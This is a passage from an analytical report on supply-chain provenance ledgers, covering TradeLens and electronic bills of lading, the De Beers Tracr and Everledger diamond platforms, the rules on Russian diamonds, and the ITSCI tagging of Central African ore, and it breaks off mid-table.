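By the end, TradeLens had handled almost 4 billion events, more than 36 million documents and over 70 million containers, according to the research firm ISG. That is about 57 events and half a document per container. The document ratio is rough because one document can cover several containers, but the figures suggest that members used TradeLens much more to track containers than to replace their paperwork.

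### A document that can exist only as a record

In *The electronic bill of lading and the architecture of trust*, Guy writes that a bill of lading serves as a receipt for the goods, as evidence of the contract to carry them, and as a document of title, which entitles its lawful holder to the cargo. Guy is general counsel of the Digital Container Shipping Association (DCSA), a standards body that large carriers founded in 2019.

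English courts have treated the bill of lading as a document of title since the late eighteenth century, and much of trade finance depends on it. The exporter can sell the coffee while it is at sea by transferring the bill. A bank that has paid the exporter can keep the bill until the roaster repays the bank, and the roaster cannot collect the coffee in the meantime.

An ordinary electronic copy of a bill of lading is not enough, because a dishonest exporter could send the same PDF to two banks and borrow against the same coffee twice. Guy argues that everyone needs to rely on a single answer to who currently controls the document. Bitcoin solved the same problem for coins, and its solution works here too. If the parties and the law accept an entry in a register as the bill, changing the holder's name in the register transfers the right to the cargo.

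TradeLens offered an electronic bill of lading. The carrier issued it, each holder could transfer it to the next, and the last holder surrendered it to the carrier in exchange for the cargo.

A blockchain is one way to keep this register, but companies have offered electronic bills since the late 1990s. Guy attributes their slow progress to law and governance. Each platform's rulebook bound only the companies that had signed it, so an exporter, a carrier and two banks all had to join the same platform. Few countries gave an electronic bill the same legal force as a paper one, and the United Kingdom did so only in 2023.

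Even if the register of holders correctly shows that the Hamburg roaster is entitled to the container, the port terminal can still release it to someone else. The carrier has to prevent this.

### Said to contain

A bill of lading raises the data-entry problem because it serves as a receipt, which describes physical goods. The carrier collects a sealed container of coffee that the exporter has already packed. Its staff can read the container and seal numbers, but they have not counted the bags inside. The carrier therefore writes that it has received one container "said to contain" 320 bags of coffee, which warns later holders of the bill that the description is the exporter's.

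The seal links the cargo in a container to its digital record. If the seal number still matches on arrival, probably nobody has opened the doors since the exporter closed them. But the number will also match if the exporter packed only 300 bags and declared more.

According to TradeLens' *Automating global logistics starts with digital documents*, software on the platform analysed the exporter's shipping instruction and checked it against a set of requirements before the process moved on. This saved the carrier's staff from editing and transferring the details by hand, which removed some chances for error. But the software also copied a false count of 320 unchanged into the bill of lading.

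The sales brochure nevertheless promised carriers "less mis-declared cargo" because of the digital audit trail. This claim has some basis. An IBM consultant told Jovanovic and colleagues that many people handle shipping data before it reaches customs, introducing errors and losing information along the way. Customs officers who receive the original documents earlier can better choose which containers to open. They can also compare the packing list with the shipping instruction, although an exporter who falsifies one will usually falsify the other to match.

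Honest entries can still mislead. MSC's digital chief pointed out that a ship reported as "arrived" may be at its berth, waiting outside the port, or in the mouth of a river with 12 hours still to go. A terminal that plans its cranes around the wrong meaning will waste most of a shift.

In an English case of 1851, lenders had advanced money against bills of lading, or cargo receipts, for goods that nobody had ever loaded. The court held that the shipowner could contradict the bills' statement that the goods were on board, so the lenders could not recover their money from him. That rule lasted until 1992. A record of who held each bill would not have helped the lenders, because the bills described no real cargo.

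### What inspectors find inside

Government inspectors in seven countries examined 77,688 containers in 2024 and found faults in 11.39% of them. The World Shipping Council, which compiled the figures, reports a rate of 11% for 2023 and a low of 6.54% for 2019.

TT Club's *IMO container inspections leave room for improvement* says that inspectors selected containers based on risk, and that most were exports. National fault rates ranged from under 2% in Chile to 55% in the Netherlands, a spread that may reflect how officials chose the containers as much as how well people packed them. TT Club expects the worldwide rate to be far higher, because all seven countries regulate shipping well. But officials who look for suspicious containers will find more faults than they would in an average sample, so the true worldwide rate could be higher or lower than the inspections found.

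Most of the faults involved warning signs, markings or stowage rather than false descriptions. ICHCA's *WSC report reveals 11.39% deficiency rate found by government cargo inspection programmes* lists 4,373 containers with missing or wrong warning signs and markings, 4,125 with badly stowed or secured cargo, and 913 with faulty documents, about 1.2% of the containers inspected. That percentage probably understates false declarations, since a shipper who hides dangerous goods will also leave off the warning signs.

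Rounds (2026) reports in *The CTU Code* that the National Cargo Bureau (NCB), an American inspection organisation, carried out more than 92,000 inspections between June 2021 and June 2026, with a failure rate of nearly 16% for containers. More than half of the faults involved poorly secured cargo. Rounds, NCB's chief operating officer, does not explain how the containers were chosen, and the total includes both dangerous and ordinary goods.

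NCB's smaller programmes show how much the choice of containers matters. In 2019, it inspected 500 containers of American imports and exports free of charge. Freight News reported that 55% failed and 8% contained misdeclared cargo, and called the inspection random, although Rounds does not. Later, NCB ran targeted checks in South Africa for a large shipping line, and 74% of the containers failed. According to Multimodal, 37% held dangerous goods that the shipper had misdeclared or not declared. None of these programmes gives a reliable rate for world trade.

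A document system can also miss bad packing when nobody has lied. The coffee exporter's papers list the bags and their weight, but normally not how firmly workers braced them, so every document can be true even if the load would shift in a storm. Inspectors looking for fire risks would have no reason to notice that the exporter had packed a cheaper grade of coffee.

### A platform owned by a rival

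In January 2018, Maersk and IBM announced a joint company, with Maersk to own 51% and IBM 49%. Competing carriers were uneasy about giving it their data. The Register (2018) quoted Rolf Habben Jansen, head of the German carrier Hapag-Lloyd, as saying it needed to become "an industry platform and not just a platform for Maersk and IBM".

Maersk and IBM dropped the joint company before the launch that August and described TradeLens as a collaboration instead. By then it had 94 partners, but only one carrier besides Maersk, according to Lloyd's List's *Maersk and IBM launch blockchain product*. The new wording changed little, since the two companies still had equal rights to the intellectual property, CoinDesk's *IBM and Maersk Struggle to Sign Partners to Shipping Blockchain* reported. Marvin Erdly, who then led TradeLens, said of the other carriers, "Without that network, we don't have a product."

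Maersk tried to reassure the other carriers. It put its side of the work into a separate business, GTD Solution, which was supposed to treat Maersk like any other customer. An advisory board gave members some influence over the platform's development, and carriers could run their own computers on the network. A shipping consultant told Jovanovic and colleagues that no arrangement was comfortable, because the carriers would block changes if they all had vetoes, but Maersk and IBM would drive them away by keeping control.

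The large carriers eventually joined. FreightWaves' *TradeLens global data-sharing platform shuttering* dates the decisions of CMA CGM and MSC to May 2019, and those of Hapag-Lloyd and Ocean Network Express (ONE) to July. IBM told CoinDesk (2019) that month that the ownership "has not changed at all". Maersk's ownership therefore delayed its rivals but did not keep them out, and the added safeguards may have been enough for them.

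After joining TradeLens, carriers still had to connect their systems to it. IBM's *CMA CGM and MSC Complete TradeLens Integration and Join as Foundation Carriers* (2020) describes more than a year of work and a pilot with 15 customers and 6,000 containers. CMA CGM and MSC finished connecting their systems in October 2020. Hapag-Lloyd and ONE finished in June 2021, almost two years after signing up.

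TradeLens then had data from ten carriers and more than 600 ports and terminals, according to IBM's *Hapag-Lloyd and Ocean Network Express Complete TradeLens Integration* (2021). The 600 cannot each have been a separate member, since TradeLens had just over 300 member organisations of all kinds, but a single terminal company can report from many ports. IBM also said the platform reached two-thirds of the world's container freight, but this was the share its carriers transported, and many of their customers did not use TradeLens.

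### Why it closed

On 29 November 2022, 17 months after Hapag-Lloyd and ONE connected to TradeLens, Maersk and IBM announced that they would shut it down. They planned to take it offline by the end of March 2023. Maersk said that "the need for full global industry collaboration has not been achieved", and that TradeLens had therefore not become commercially viable.

This probably means that too few of the companies that ship goods were willing to pay. It can't mainly mean that carriers refused to take part, because five of the six largest were already connected. The exception was China's COSCO, which had helped to found a rival network.

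*The closure of TradeLens*, published by the Port of Barcelona's PierNext, supports this reading. Javier Gallardo, who directs the port's own data-exchange system, said that customers wanted tracking but not at such a high price. Terminals and forwarders supplied data and got little back. Andrés Garrido, who runs a shipping blockchain company, said that forwarders suspected Maersk of wanting to replace them. Both men worked in competing or related businesses, but Gallardo's system had exchanged data with TradeLens, so he knew from experience what it offered data suppliers.

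Maersk could have afforded to keep funding TradeLens. ABI Research noted that high freight rates had just given the company record years, and took the closure as a sign that Maersk would not keep funding an open network without wider support. ISG judged that TradeLens had fallen short of Maersk's business case.

In *Exploring the failure factors of blockchain adopting projects*, Najati puts more weight on governance, blaming weak engagement, unclear rules and worries about confidentiality. These worries clearly delayed TradeLens. They are a weaker explanation for its closure, because the carriers with the most to fear from Maersk had joined by 2021, but forwarders may still have had such worries.

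Price and participation were probably parts of the same problem. A coffee exporter might pay for a service that covered every carrier, terminal and customs office it used, but would pay much less for one with gaps. TradeLens needed more members to fill those gaps, but it needed a service worth paying for to attract them. Maersk and IBM would have had to cover the losses until enough companies joined, and they ended the project after more than four years. None of these accounts lists false entries as a reason for the closure.

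Gallardo also thought that a more traditional technology might have provided the same service for less. That may be true, but it is hard to show that the blockchain caused TradeLens to fail, because a rival built on the same software is still running.

### What carriers use now

That rival is the Global Shipping Business Network (GSBN), a not-for-profit consortium in Hong Kong. According to Splash247's *Maersk and IBM fold TradeLens*, its founders included COSCO, Hapag-Lloyd and several terminal operators, so Hapag-Lloyd took part in both networks. GSBN also runs on Hyperledger Fabric.

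GSBN began with the narrower task of helping the carrier, the terminal and the importer agree that the terminal may release a container once it reaches port. LF Decentralized Trust's *GSBN simplifies global trade with Hyperledger Fabric* (2022) credits the network with cutting this step from days to hours. The source promotes the software, but the choice of task makes sense regardless, because a release system can be useful at one port with a few companies, while end-to-end tracking needs nearly everyone on the route. GSBN was also a not-for-profit owned by several shipping companies, so it did not have to meet a single competitor's financial targets.

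GSBN later moved into electronic bills of lading and had processed over 550,000 of them by June 2025, India Seatrade News reported. The shipowners' association BIMCO (2026) puts the number of paper bills still in use at more than 45 million a year, so GSBN's total by June 2025 was little more than 1% of one year's paper bills. BIMCO joined GSBN's board in September 2026.

Carriers now rely more on common data standards for tracking. DCSA defines events such as a ship's arrival and publishes a standard way for one company's computer to request data on these events from another's. Each carrier keeps its own data and answers requests directly, so nobody has to join or pay for a central platform. Companies were making more than 120 million tracking requests this way each month by 2024, according to DCSA.

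Electronic bills rose from 1.2% of all bills of lading in 2021 to nearly 5% in the first half of 2024, according to GTR's *eBL adoption doubles to 5% but barriers to digitisation remain, DCSA finds*. DCSA put the share at around 11% in 2025. A slide in DCSA's *Unlocking Digital Trade* (November 2025) gives 12.8% but doesn't specify the period or which bills it counts. DCSA's carriers aim for 50% by 2028, roughly four times the 2025 figures, and 100% by 2030.

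One obstacle was that a company on one platform could not transfer a bill of lading to a company on another. In May 2025, DCSA organised the first live transfer between two platforms that followed its standards, for a shipment from Brazil to China. The exporter and the recipient both belonged to the pulp company Suzano, and the bill named a fixed recipient. The pilot therefore tested the technology and the contracts, but not a sale between unrelated companies that might try to cheat each other.

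According to DCSA (2026), five platforms had adopted the shared rules by June 2026, and the insurers that cover most of the world's shipping had approved them. The design includes a Control Tracking Registry that records which platform controls each bill. Without it, a dishonest exporter might present copies of the same bill to banks on two different platforms, and neither platform's records would show a duplicate.

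An electronic bill of lading still repeats what the shipper declared about a sealed container. Carriers address false declarations separately, through a Cargo Safety Program that the World Shipping Council launched in 2025. The program uses AI software to screen cargo information for signs of misdeclared dangerous goods, and a common procedure for inspecting containers.

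## Diamonds: Tracr and Everledger

Tracr, a ledger that tracks diamonds from mine to shop, is still running. The mining company De Beers began developing it in 2018 and had registered more than five million rough stones on it by May 2026. Everledger, a start-up founded in 2015 to record diamonds on a blockchain, ran out of money in 2023.

Diamonds suit a provenance ledger better than mangoes or containers of coffee do, because a scanner can recognise an individual stone without a label or seal. A laboratory can often recognise the same stone after it has been cut. This makes substitution much harder, but the mining company could still lie about where it found the stone.

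### From 100 stones to five million

De Beers tracked 100 stones in its 2018 pilot. Bulbulia (2022) reported in *De Beers introduces pioneer blockchain-backed diamond source platform at scale* that the company had registered a quarter of its production by value at its first three sales of 2022. According to Diamond World, that share had passed half by the time De Beers opened the platform to the rest of the industry in 2023.

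The number of stones has grown quickly since. De Beers' sustainability report for 2024 put it at nearly three million, according to Rough & Polished, whose article *Wesley Tucker to step down as CEO of De Beers' Tracr platform* (2025) gave a total above four million by December 2025. In a joint announcement, De Beers and the Gemological Institute of America (GIA), a large diamond-grading laboratory, gave the latest figures as more than five million stones and about two-thirds of De Beers' rough production by value (GIA, 2026).

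A platform's share of production by value is a poor measure of how many stones it leaves out. If a mine produced 100 large stones worth $1,000 each and 900 small ones worth $50 each, registering only the large stones would cover 69% of its output by value but 10% of its stones.

The ledger's capacity probably doesn't limit coverage. De Beers said in 2022 that Tracr could register a million diamonds a week, enough to record all five million in five weeks. But somebody has to handle and scan each stone first, which takes about as much work for a cheap diamond as for an expensive one.

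### One stone from mine to shop

When De Beers recovers a 3.00-carat (0.6-gram) rough diamond in Botswana, its staff scan it and upload a "digital twin", according to Rapaport's *The Top Diamond-Tracking Programs and How They Work*. This record includes the stone's weight and source. Since January 2025, Tracr has been able to name a single country of origin for De Beers diamonds, and De Beers has registered all its new rough stones of one carat and above.

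De Beers then sells the stone in a box with others to a sightholder, one of the approved buyers at its regular sales. The buyer's factory, perhaps in the Indian city of Surat, scans it again. Tracr's *Rough check* explains how software compares this scan with the producer's. The software first narrows the search to stones from the same batch or box, and then to those with a similar weight and structure. It then uses the detailed surface scan as the stone's fingerprint to find the best match among those that remain.

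The factory cuts the rough into two polished diamonds of 1.02 and 0.41 carats, and most of the other 1.57 carats becomes dust. According to Tracr's *Security and Privacy*, the platform stores the source, the rough weight, how the factory worked the stone, and the measurements of the finished diamonds. The record can also hold images, grading reports and inscription numbers. When the factory sells a polished stone, it transfers the digital record to the buyer, who can pass it on to a retailer (Tracr, *How it works*).

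An owner who wants an outside check can send the 1.02-carat diamond to GIA with its 25-character Tracr code. GIA's *Provenance, Powered by Tracr™* says the laboratory tries to match the polished stone to its recorded rough. If it succeeds, GIA adds the country of origin to its grading report. The service accepts only loose natural diamonds on the D-to-Z colour scale, which runs from colourless to light yellow. GIA first tried the service with some sightholders and opened it widely in April 2026, according to National Jeweler's *GIA's Tracr Investment Is First Step Toward Industry-Owned Platform*.

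### Why a diamond can identify itself

The scan at the factory works because each rough diamond has its own outline, pits and ridges, and is hard enough to keep them on the journey from Botswana to Surat. A mango ripens and bruises within days, so a scan made at the farm would soon stop matching the fruit, and each mango is worth too little to justify the effort.

Cutting destroys the surface used for the first match, so a laboratory needs features that survive cutting to connect a polished stone to its rough. GIA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, written for its own origin service, says that the laboratory compares physical dimensions, spectrographic data, video and still images. It uses them in combination because no single feature is enough. The Tracr service presumably uses a similar method.

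The dimensions show whether the polished stone could have fitted inside the rough. The images can show inclusions, which are tiny crystals and cracks inside the diamond. Grinding away the outside removes some inclusions but leaves the rest in place, so their arrangement can help match the polished stone to the rough. Spectrographic data record how the stone absorbs or emits light of different colours, which depends partly on impurities such as nitrogen.

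Weight alone would be a poor check. Suppose the factory keeps the genuine 0.41-carat diamond and attaches its record to a 0.50-carat Russian one. The two recorded stones would then weigh 1.52 carats, well under the 3.00 carats of rough, so a quantity balance would not reveal the swap. A laboratory could still notice that the Russian stone's inclusions do not appear in the images of the rough. The comparison is probably harder with a very clear diamond, which has few inclusions.

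The buyer's own measurements may not reveal the swap either. The factory supplies the measurements of the polished stone, and if it swaps the stones before measuring, the record will match the Russian stone. Only a comparison with the original rough would reveal the swap.

Sarine, a company that makes diamond-scanning equipment, sells a competing system. Sarine's *From Rough to Polished* describes checking the finished diamond's proportions, inclusions and other features against the factory's final cutting plan. This can detect a swap between planning and polishing. But if the factory planned the cuts on the wrong rough stone, the finished diamond would match the plan and still be recorded with the wrong origin.

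### How often is the match wrong?

Neither Tracr nor GIA appears to have published an error rate. Buyers would need to know both the share of genuine stones that the system fails to recognise and the share of wrong stones that it accepts.

The second rate depends heavily on how many stones the software searches. Suppose two different rough diamonds have a 1 in 100,000 chance of looking similar enough to count as a match. Comparing a wrong stone with 200 others from one box would produce a false match 0.2% of the time. Comparing it with all five million stones on Tracr would produce about 50 false matches. Narrowing the search by box and weight is therefore essential to accuracy, and it is also faster, but a wrong box number can exclude the right stone from the search.

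Some stone in the box will always be the closest match, even if the factory has scanned a diamond that De Beers never sold, so the software needs a minimum score below which it reports no match. Raising that minimum reduces false matches but rejects more genuine stones. A claim that the system "matches" diamonds therefore means little unless the reader knows what minimum its operators chose.

Cheats add to the risk from random errors because they can choose which stones to submit. A factory could search thousands of Russian diamonds for one that resembles a registered stone. This seems impractical for rough diamonds, since the whole surface would have to match, but it may be easier for small, clear polished ones. An independent laboratory could test this by submitting known substitutes, without telling the graders which they were, and publish the results.

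A swap earns only the difference in price between a documented and an undocumented diamond, because the factory must still sell the genuine De Beers stone without its record. If a documented stone sells for $4,400 and an undocumented one of the same quality for $4,000, the factory gains $400. Bans on Russian stones widen this gap and so make the swap more tempting.

### Who vouches for the first entry?

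Matching a polished stone to its rough proves only that they are the same diamond. If the producer recorded the wrong country for the rough, GIA's report will repeat the mistake. Gemmologists have no generally accepted test for determining which country a diamond was mined in from the stone alone, so GIA usually could not correct the mistake.

The people who register stones for the producer are best placed to enter a false origin. An employee could scan a diamond bought elsewhere and record it as newly mined, or accidentally put a Canadian stone in the wrong tray. De Beers has little obvious reason to falsify origins on a large scale, because it would risk the reputation of billions of dollars' worth of its own diamonds to earn a margin on other people's stones.

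Smaller producers may be more tempted to register diamonds they didn't mine. Tracr wants more of them to join, and some mining companies also trade diamonds. Like the mango farm, a mine could buy cheap Russian rough and register it as its own output, and every later scan would match. To detect this, an auditor would need to compare the registered total with the amount of ore the mine had processed and that ore's usual yield. Stones of an unusual size or colour for the mine might also arouse suspicion.

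Bulbulia reports that the Responsible Jewellery Council, an industry standards body, has certified De Beers' provenance claims. Companies that join Tracr must belong to the council or follow De Beers' own Best Practice Principles, according to Rapaport. These rules apply to companies, so they make careful record-keeping more likely but don't confirm where a particular stone came from.

De Beers also audits its buyers under its Pipeline Integrity programme. Bulbulia mentions the programme but does not say what the auditors check, and De Beers' announcements about Tracr do not explain it either. The most useful audits would cover what happens between the factory's scan and the finished diamond. Auditors could weigh the rough that enters the factory, compare it with the polished stones that leave, and check that workers keep De Beers diamonds apart from others. Surprise visits would be more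 informative than announced ones, since a factory can change its practices for the day of an announced visit.

Tracr's records have only fairly recently been able to name a single country of origin. De Beers mines in Botswana, Canada, Namibia and South Africa, and it has long mixed stones from different countries when sorting them for sale. Tracr had registered nearly three million diamonds by the time single countries became available, so a large part of the five million registered today may be traceable to De Beers but not to one country. That is enough to show that a stone is not Russian, but not enough for a customer who specifically wants to support Botswana.

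### Small stones, mixed parcels and other mines

De Beers registers all new rough diamonds of one carat and above, but has not committed to registering smaller stones. Since cutting often removes more than half the weight, a one-carat rough diamond might yield a polished one of 0.4 or 0.5 carats. The threshold therefore covers most diamonds used as the main stone in an engagement ring, but few of the tiny ones set around it.

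Traders sell these tiny diamonds in parcels that can hold hundreds or thousands. If scanning and matching cost $5 a stone, a parcel of 1,000 diamonds worth $3 each would cost $5,000 to trace and $3,000 to buy. Cheaper scanners may make smaller stones worth tracing, but for now the practical alternative is to keep whole parcels separate and record their total weight.

If a dealer has to match only a parcel's total weight, they can sell some of the documented stones without papers and replace them with undocumented ones of the same weight. Dealers have more chances to do this when they combine and re-sort parcels more often. They routinely sort stones by size and quality, so mixing is not suspicious in itself.

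The lack of a Tracr record does not suggest anything improper about a diamond. The stone may come from a mine in Angola that has never joined, or somebody may have bought it years before Tracr existed. If every legitimate mine used the platform, a new stone without a record would stand out. At present, a dealer can sell a Russian diamond among the many stones without records and does not need to forge a Tracr entry.

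Rival miners have reason to hesitate before joining Tracr, since De Beers could learn a lot about their business from their production records. Shipping lines had the same concern about Maersk's ownership of TradeLens. Tracr gives each participant its own version of the platform, and other members need that participant's permission to see its data. Competitors still have to trust the company that runs the software, which is one reason De Beers wants to share ownership.

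### What origin says about labour and conflict

A customer cannot learn about miners' pay or safety from the country named on a grading report, because both can differ greatly between mines in the same country. A diamond from a well-run mine in Botswana may also be cut in a badly run factory elsewhere, and Tracr's record of the cutting would describe the stone but not the factory's working conditions.

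GIA nevertheless tells jewellers that its service lets them speak with more confidence about "the positive impact of natural diamonds". A known origin makes this easier. A customer who learns that a stone came from Botswana can read about De Beers' mines there, and a journalist who finds abuses at a mine can ask which shops sold its diamonds. But the evidence about working conditions still has to come from someone who has investigated them.

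Since 2003, governments have certified exports of rough diamonds as "conflict-free" under the Kimberley Process, an agreement meant to stop rebel groups from financing wars with diamonds. Its definition of a conflict diamond does not cover stones whose sale funds a government's war. Russian diamonds could therefore carry valid Kimberley certificates after Russia invaded Ukraine, and Western governments had to write separate rules to exclude them.

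### GIA's stake in Tracr

On 29 May 2026, De Beers and GIA announced a signed agreement for GIA to buy 30% of Tracr. As of early December 2026, neither appears to have announced that the sale has closed. Some reports treated the purchase as complete, including Bates's *Why GIA Bought a Stake in De Beers Blockchain Program Tracr*, which said that GIA "had taken" the stake. Two weeks after the announcement, however, Zhu (2026), in *Natural diamond firms turn to blockchain traceability amid lab-grown competition*, still described GIA as "set to acquire" it.

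The companies presented the deal as a step toward making Tracr independent. It had already brought Tracr and GIA closer together, and Jillian Wolk, who became Tracr's chief executive on 1 May, came from GIA. GIA is a laboratory and does not mine diamonds, so De Beers' rivals may find it a more acceptable part-owner, although De Beers would presumably still hold most of the shares.

The deal would also give GIA a financial interest in a platform whose records it checks. If its graders found many polished stones that did not match their rough, publishing the failures could reduce the value of GIA's investment. GIA would not necessarily hide them, but this conflict of interest would make a published failure rate, or occasional checks by a competing laboratory, more useful.

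De Beers may soon have a new owner too. IDEX Online's *Richemont and Signet "Could Buy Stake in De Beers"* reported in October 2026 that Anglo American, the parent company of De Beers, had chosen a consortium led by a former De Beers chief executive as preferred bidder. Richemont, which owns Cartier, and Signet, a large American jewellery retailer, were reportedly in talks to join it. Retailers that owned part of De Beers might want to use Tracr in their shops, but a new owner could also decide that the platform costs too much.

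Tracr has so far had an advantage over start-ups because De Beers can justify paying for it if it helps to sell diamonds, even if the platform earns little from its users. De Beers' natural diamonds compete with cheaper laboratory-grown stones, which cannot have a documented journey from an African mine.

### Why Everledger collapsed

Everledger began at the other end of the supply chain, with polished diamonds that laboratories had already graded. A grading report gives a stone's weight, dimensions, colour and clarity, and many graded diamonds have a microscopic report number on the edge. Everledger could use these details to help a jeweller or an insurer recognise a particular diamond. It could not use them to show where the diamond came from, because nobody had recorded which rough stone it was cut from.

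This approach let Everledger work with existing stones from any mine without the producer's permission. The company was among the first major users of Hyperledger Fabric, according to Ledger Insights' *ESG, blockchain traceability startup Everledger goes bust*. It later moved into other minerals and luxury goods, and in 2022 it started a trial with Ford to track electric-car batteries.

Everledger raised about $55 million in investment and grants over eight years, according to Startup Daily, which was probably counting in Australian dollars. The Chinese technology company Tencent was one of its main backers. Everledger still depended on new investment when it ran into trouble.

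The clearest evidence of what happened to Everledger is in the accounts of its British holding company, which Ledger Insights examined. Everledger agreed a £5.7 million funding deal in November 2022 and received £1.6 million. The other £4.1 million depended on conditions that had to be met in the first quarter of 2023, and it never arrived. The company dismissed its Australian staff on 31 March, and its Australian business went into administration on 24 April.

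Leanne Kemp, the founder, told Rapaport that "external reasons and pressures on this investor" had caused the missing payment. She expected customers to keep their service. But on 11 May, liquidators took over the British parent, Foreverhold Limited, and began trying to sell the blockchain platform, according to the trade magazine Jeweller. An Australian filing showed that the local company owed A$368,000 to the tax office and A$9 million to Foreverhold.

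Kemp denied that Everledger had burned through its money, and said the company had planned this as its last outside funding round before it became profitable. By that account, it was still losing money after eight years. The missing £4.1 million triggered the collapse because the business could not yet cover its costs.

The investor's reason for not paying is less clear. The published accounts of the deal omit its conditions, so the investor may have had its own problems, as Kemp said, or Everledger may have missed a target. None of the accounts gives false entries or a loss of customer trust in the records as a cause. The trade publication JCK still named Everledger in December 2025 as a possible source of evidence for diamond importers, so a buyer may have kept some of the service running.

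### The ban on Russian diamonds

Everledger failed shortly before governments gave the diamond trade a much stronger reason to document origin. In December 2023, G7 leaders agreed to restrict imports of Russian diamonds, including those cut elsewhere. Russia is the world's largest producer, with about 30% of rough diamond output by volume. The European Commission's *Restrictions on Diamonds* (2025) estimates that diamonds brought Russia about €4 billion a year, including around €1.5 billion from EU imports.

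Banning direct shipments from Russia was relatively simple, but most rough diamonds go to India for cutting, and a Russian stone polished in Surat looks like any other. Customs officers therefore needed evidence of where each stone had been before it reached the factory. The EU introduced its rules in stages.

| Date | Main change in the EU |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2024 | Ban on diamonds from Russia or shipped through it |
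| 1 March 2024 | Ban covers Russian natural diamonds of 1 carat or more processed in other countries |
| 1 September 2024 | Threshold for these stones falls to 0.5 carats |
| 1 March 2025 | Kimberley certificates for rough must name every country of mining |
| 1 January 2026 | Guidance tells importers of polished stones to sign a statement of origin |
| 24 April 2026 | Amended law makes the statement mandatory |

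The EU has a fairly strong control point for rough diamonds. Nearly all its imports of them pass through the Diamond Office in Antwerp, where officials check the stones and issue a certificate with a 35-digit number. But the officials rely on the accompanying papers for where the stones were mined, and a certificate for a mixed parcel can list Botswana and Angola without identifying which stones came from which country.

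The EU had planned something closer to Tracr for polished stones. Jeweller's *Another setback for European Union’s diamond tracking scheme* recounts that it promised a "robust" system of traceability and certification by September 2024, then moved the deadline to March 2025 and again to January 2026. According to JCK, officials had said that importers would have to use a digital traceability platform from 2026, but they dropped this requirement shortly before it was due to start. The Commission blamed differences between countries over what evidence to require, while the Antwerp trade body AWDC told JCK that some smaller companies had not yet begun to build a system.

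Importers instead sign a Due Diligence Statement on Diamond Origin, declaring that the stones are not Russian and that they took reasonable steps to check. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (Council of the European Union, 2026) made the statement compulsory from 24 April 2026 for natural polished diamonds of 0.5 carats and above. It did not bring back the compulsory platform.

AWDC's *EU Import Guidelines* (2025) describes this as an obligation of effort, not of result. An importer can support the statement with Kimberley certificates, invoices, transport papers or a laboratory report. AWDC treats data from a platform such as Tracr as "complementary evidence", while the Commission recommends it. Officials may make spot checks, and AWDC's spokesperson said an importer who relied on a supplier's word should at least "keep the email that proves that you asked".

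These forms of evidence differ greatly in strength. If GIA has matched a polished diamond to rough that De Beers registered in Botswana, the diamond could be Russian only if the first entry was false or the match was mistaken. One dealer's lie is enough to hide a Russian origin if the importer has only an email from that dealer in Surat. Since the law accepts either form of evidence when the importer's efforts were reasonable, a company concerned mainly with compliance may choose the email. The ban has created demand for proof of origin, but less demand for expensive proof than the original plan would have.

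Exemptions weaken that demand further. The EU has indefinitely postponed its ban on jewellery made in third countries with Russian diamonds. An importer can therefore bring in a ring made in India with a one-carat Russian diamond polished there, but not the same diamond loose. Russian diamonds that weigh less than 0.5 carats after polishing in India are also exempt.

Traders may also sell Russian diamonds that left Russia before the restrictions began. IDEX Online's *US Extends Russian Diamond Import Waiver to 2027* reports that in August 2026 the United States extended a similar exemption by a year, to 1 September 2027. For these stones, the importer has to prove when the diamond was outside Russia, and a dealer might claim that a newly mined stone is old stock.

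A ledger could help show that a diamond was mined before a certain date. If a dealer scanned a diamond and recorded it on a well-kept ledger in January 2024, a later scan could show that it was the same stone. A dealer could not backdate such a record for a diamond mined in 2026. Antwerp's optional registry for old stocks can do much the same without a blockchain, if traders trust the authority that keeps it.

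The United States, the largest market for diamond jewellery, has not adopted the EU's approach. It bans Russian diamonds of 0.5 carats and above, but Rapaport's *EU Delays Traceability Rules, Requires Specific Mining Origin on Certs* notes that the country never publicly committed to the G7's traceability date. American customs planned to make importers declare the country of mining from April 2025, but National Jeweler's *Customs Indefinitely Postpones Requirement to Disclose Country of Mining* (2025) reported that the agency then replaced the start date with "TBD".

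Russia's government presents these delays as a failure. In Kommersant's *Минфин ожидает подорожания бриллиантов в странах G7* (2026), published on 30 November, deputy finance minister Alexei Moiseev said he could not imagine how anyone could check every diamond. Moiseev has an obvious interest in discouraging the attempt, but he is largely right about stones that nobody recorded before cutting. A laboratory can meaningfully check a diamond that a mine scanned as rough, and the number of such diamonds is growing by more than a million a year.

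## Tin, tantalum and tungsten: tagged sacks in Central Africa

Coltan is the ore of tantalum, a metal used in electronic components called capacitors. Once a trader has washed a batch and mixed it with ore from another pit, nobody can recognise it, unlike a polished diamond, which a laboratory can match to its rough stone. The Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC) and Rwanda supply a large share of the world's coltan, mostly from miners with hand tools, who also dig tin and tungsten ores. Armed groups in eastern DRC have fought over the mines and taxed the trade for decades.

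The best-known attempt to keep ore that funds armed groups out of electronics is the International Tin Supply Chain Initiative (ITSCI), which two industry associations began setting up in 2009. A numbered tag on each sack links the ore to its records. ITSCI is not a blockchain, and its basic records are logbook entries. But investigators have visited its mines and compared the records with what miners could have dug, so it offers more direct evidence of false entries than the food, shipping and diamond ledgers do.

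### How a sack gets its tag

*The ITSCI Laundromat* (2022), a report by the campaign group Global Witness, describes how sacks of ore are tagged. In the DRC, officials or independent auditors first inspect a mine. They rate it "green" if they find no armed groups there and no children under 15 or pregnant women at work. At the mine, a government agent seals each sack with a tag and writes the tag number, the weight and the mine's name in a logbook. If a trader later opens the sack to clean the ore, another official seals it with a second tag. The sack then goes to an exporter and on to a smelter. Rwandan officials follow much the same steps.

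Pact, an American non-profit, monitors the mines and distributes the tags. It estimates each mine's output and issues tags to match this estimate, called a baseline. This is a form of quantity balance, since a mine that can produce two tonnes a month should receive only enough tags for about two tonnes. But nothing links a tag to particular ore, so anyone with a spare tag can use it on a sack from anywhere.

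Smelters and electronics companies use ITSCI's records to show that they have checked their suppliers, as American and EU laws require. In 2018, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, assessed ITSCI's standard and found it fully in line with the OECD's own guidance on responsible sourcing.

### More ore than the mines could dig

Global Witness spent six months of 2021 visiting more than ten mining areas in eastern DRC. It interviewed over 90 people and reviewed dozens of videos. For several trading centres, it compared the weight of ore that officials had tagged with estimates of what the approved mines produced. It also drew on work by the UN Group of Experts, which monitors sanctions on the DRC.

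| Mines | Period | Tonnes on record | Estimated tonnes produced | Source of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven around Nzibira | January to March 2021 | 82.9 | 16.1 | Government and industry officials |
| Two near Lubuhu | January to March 2021 | 29.9 | 2.0 | Government officials and an industry expert |
| Three at Rubaya | 2020 | 402 | 72–84 | Local miners |
| The same three at Rubaya | 2020 | 402 | 24–36 | UN sources |

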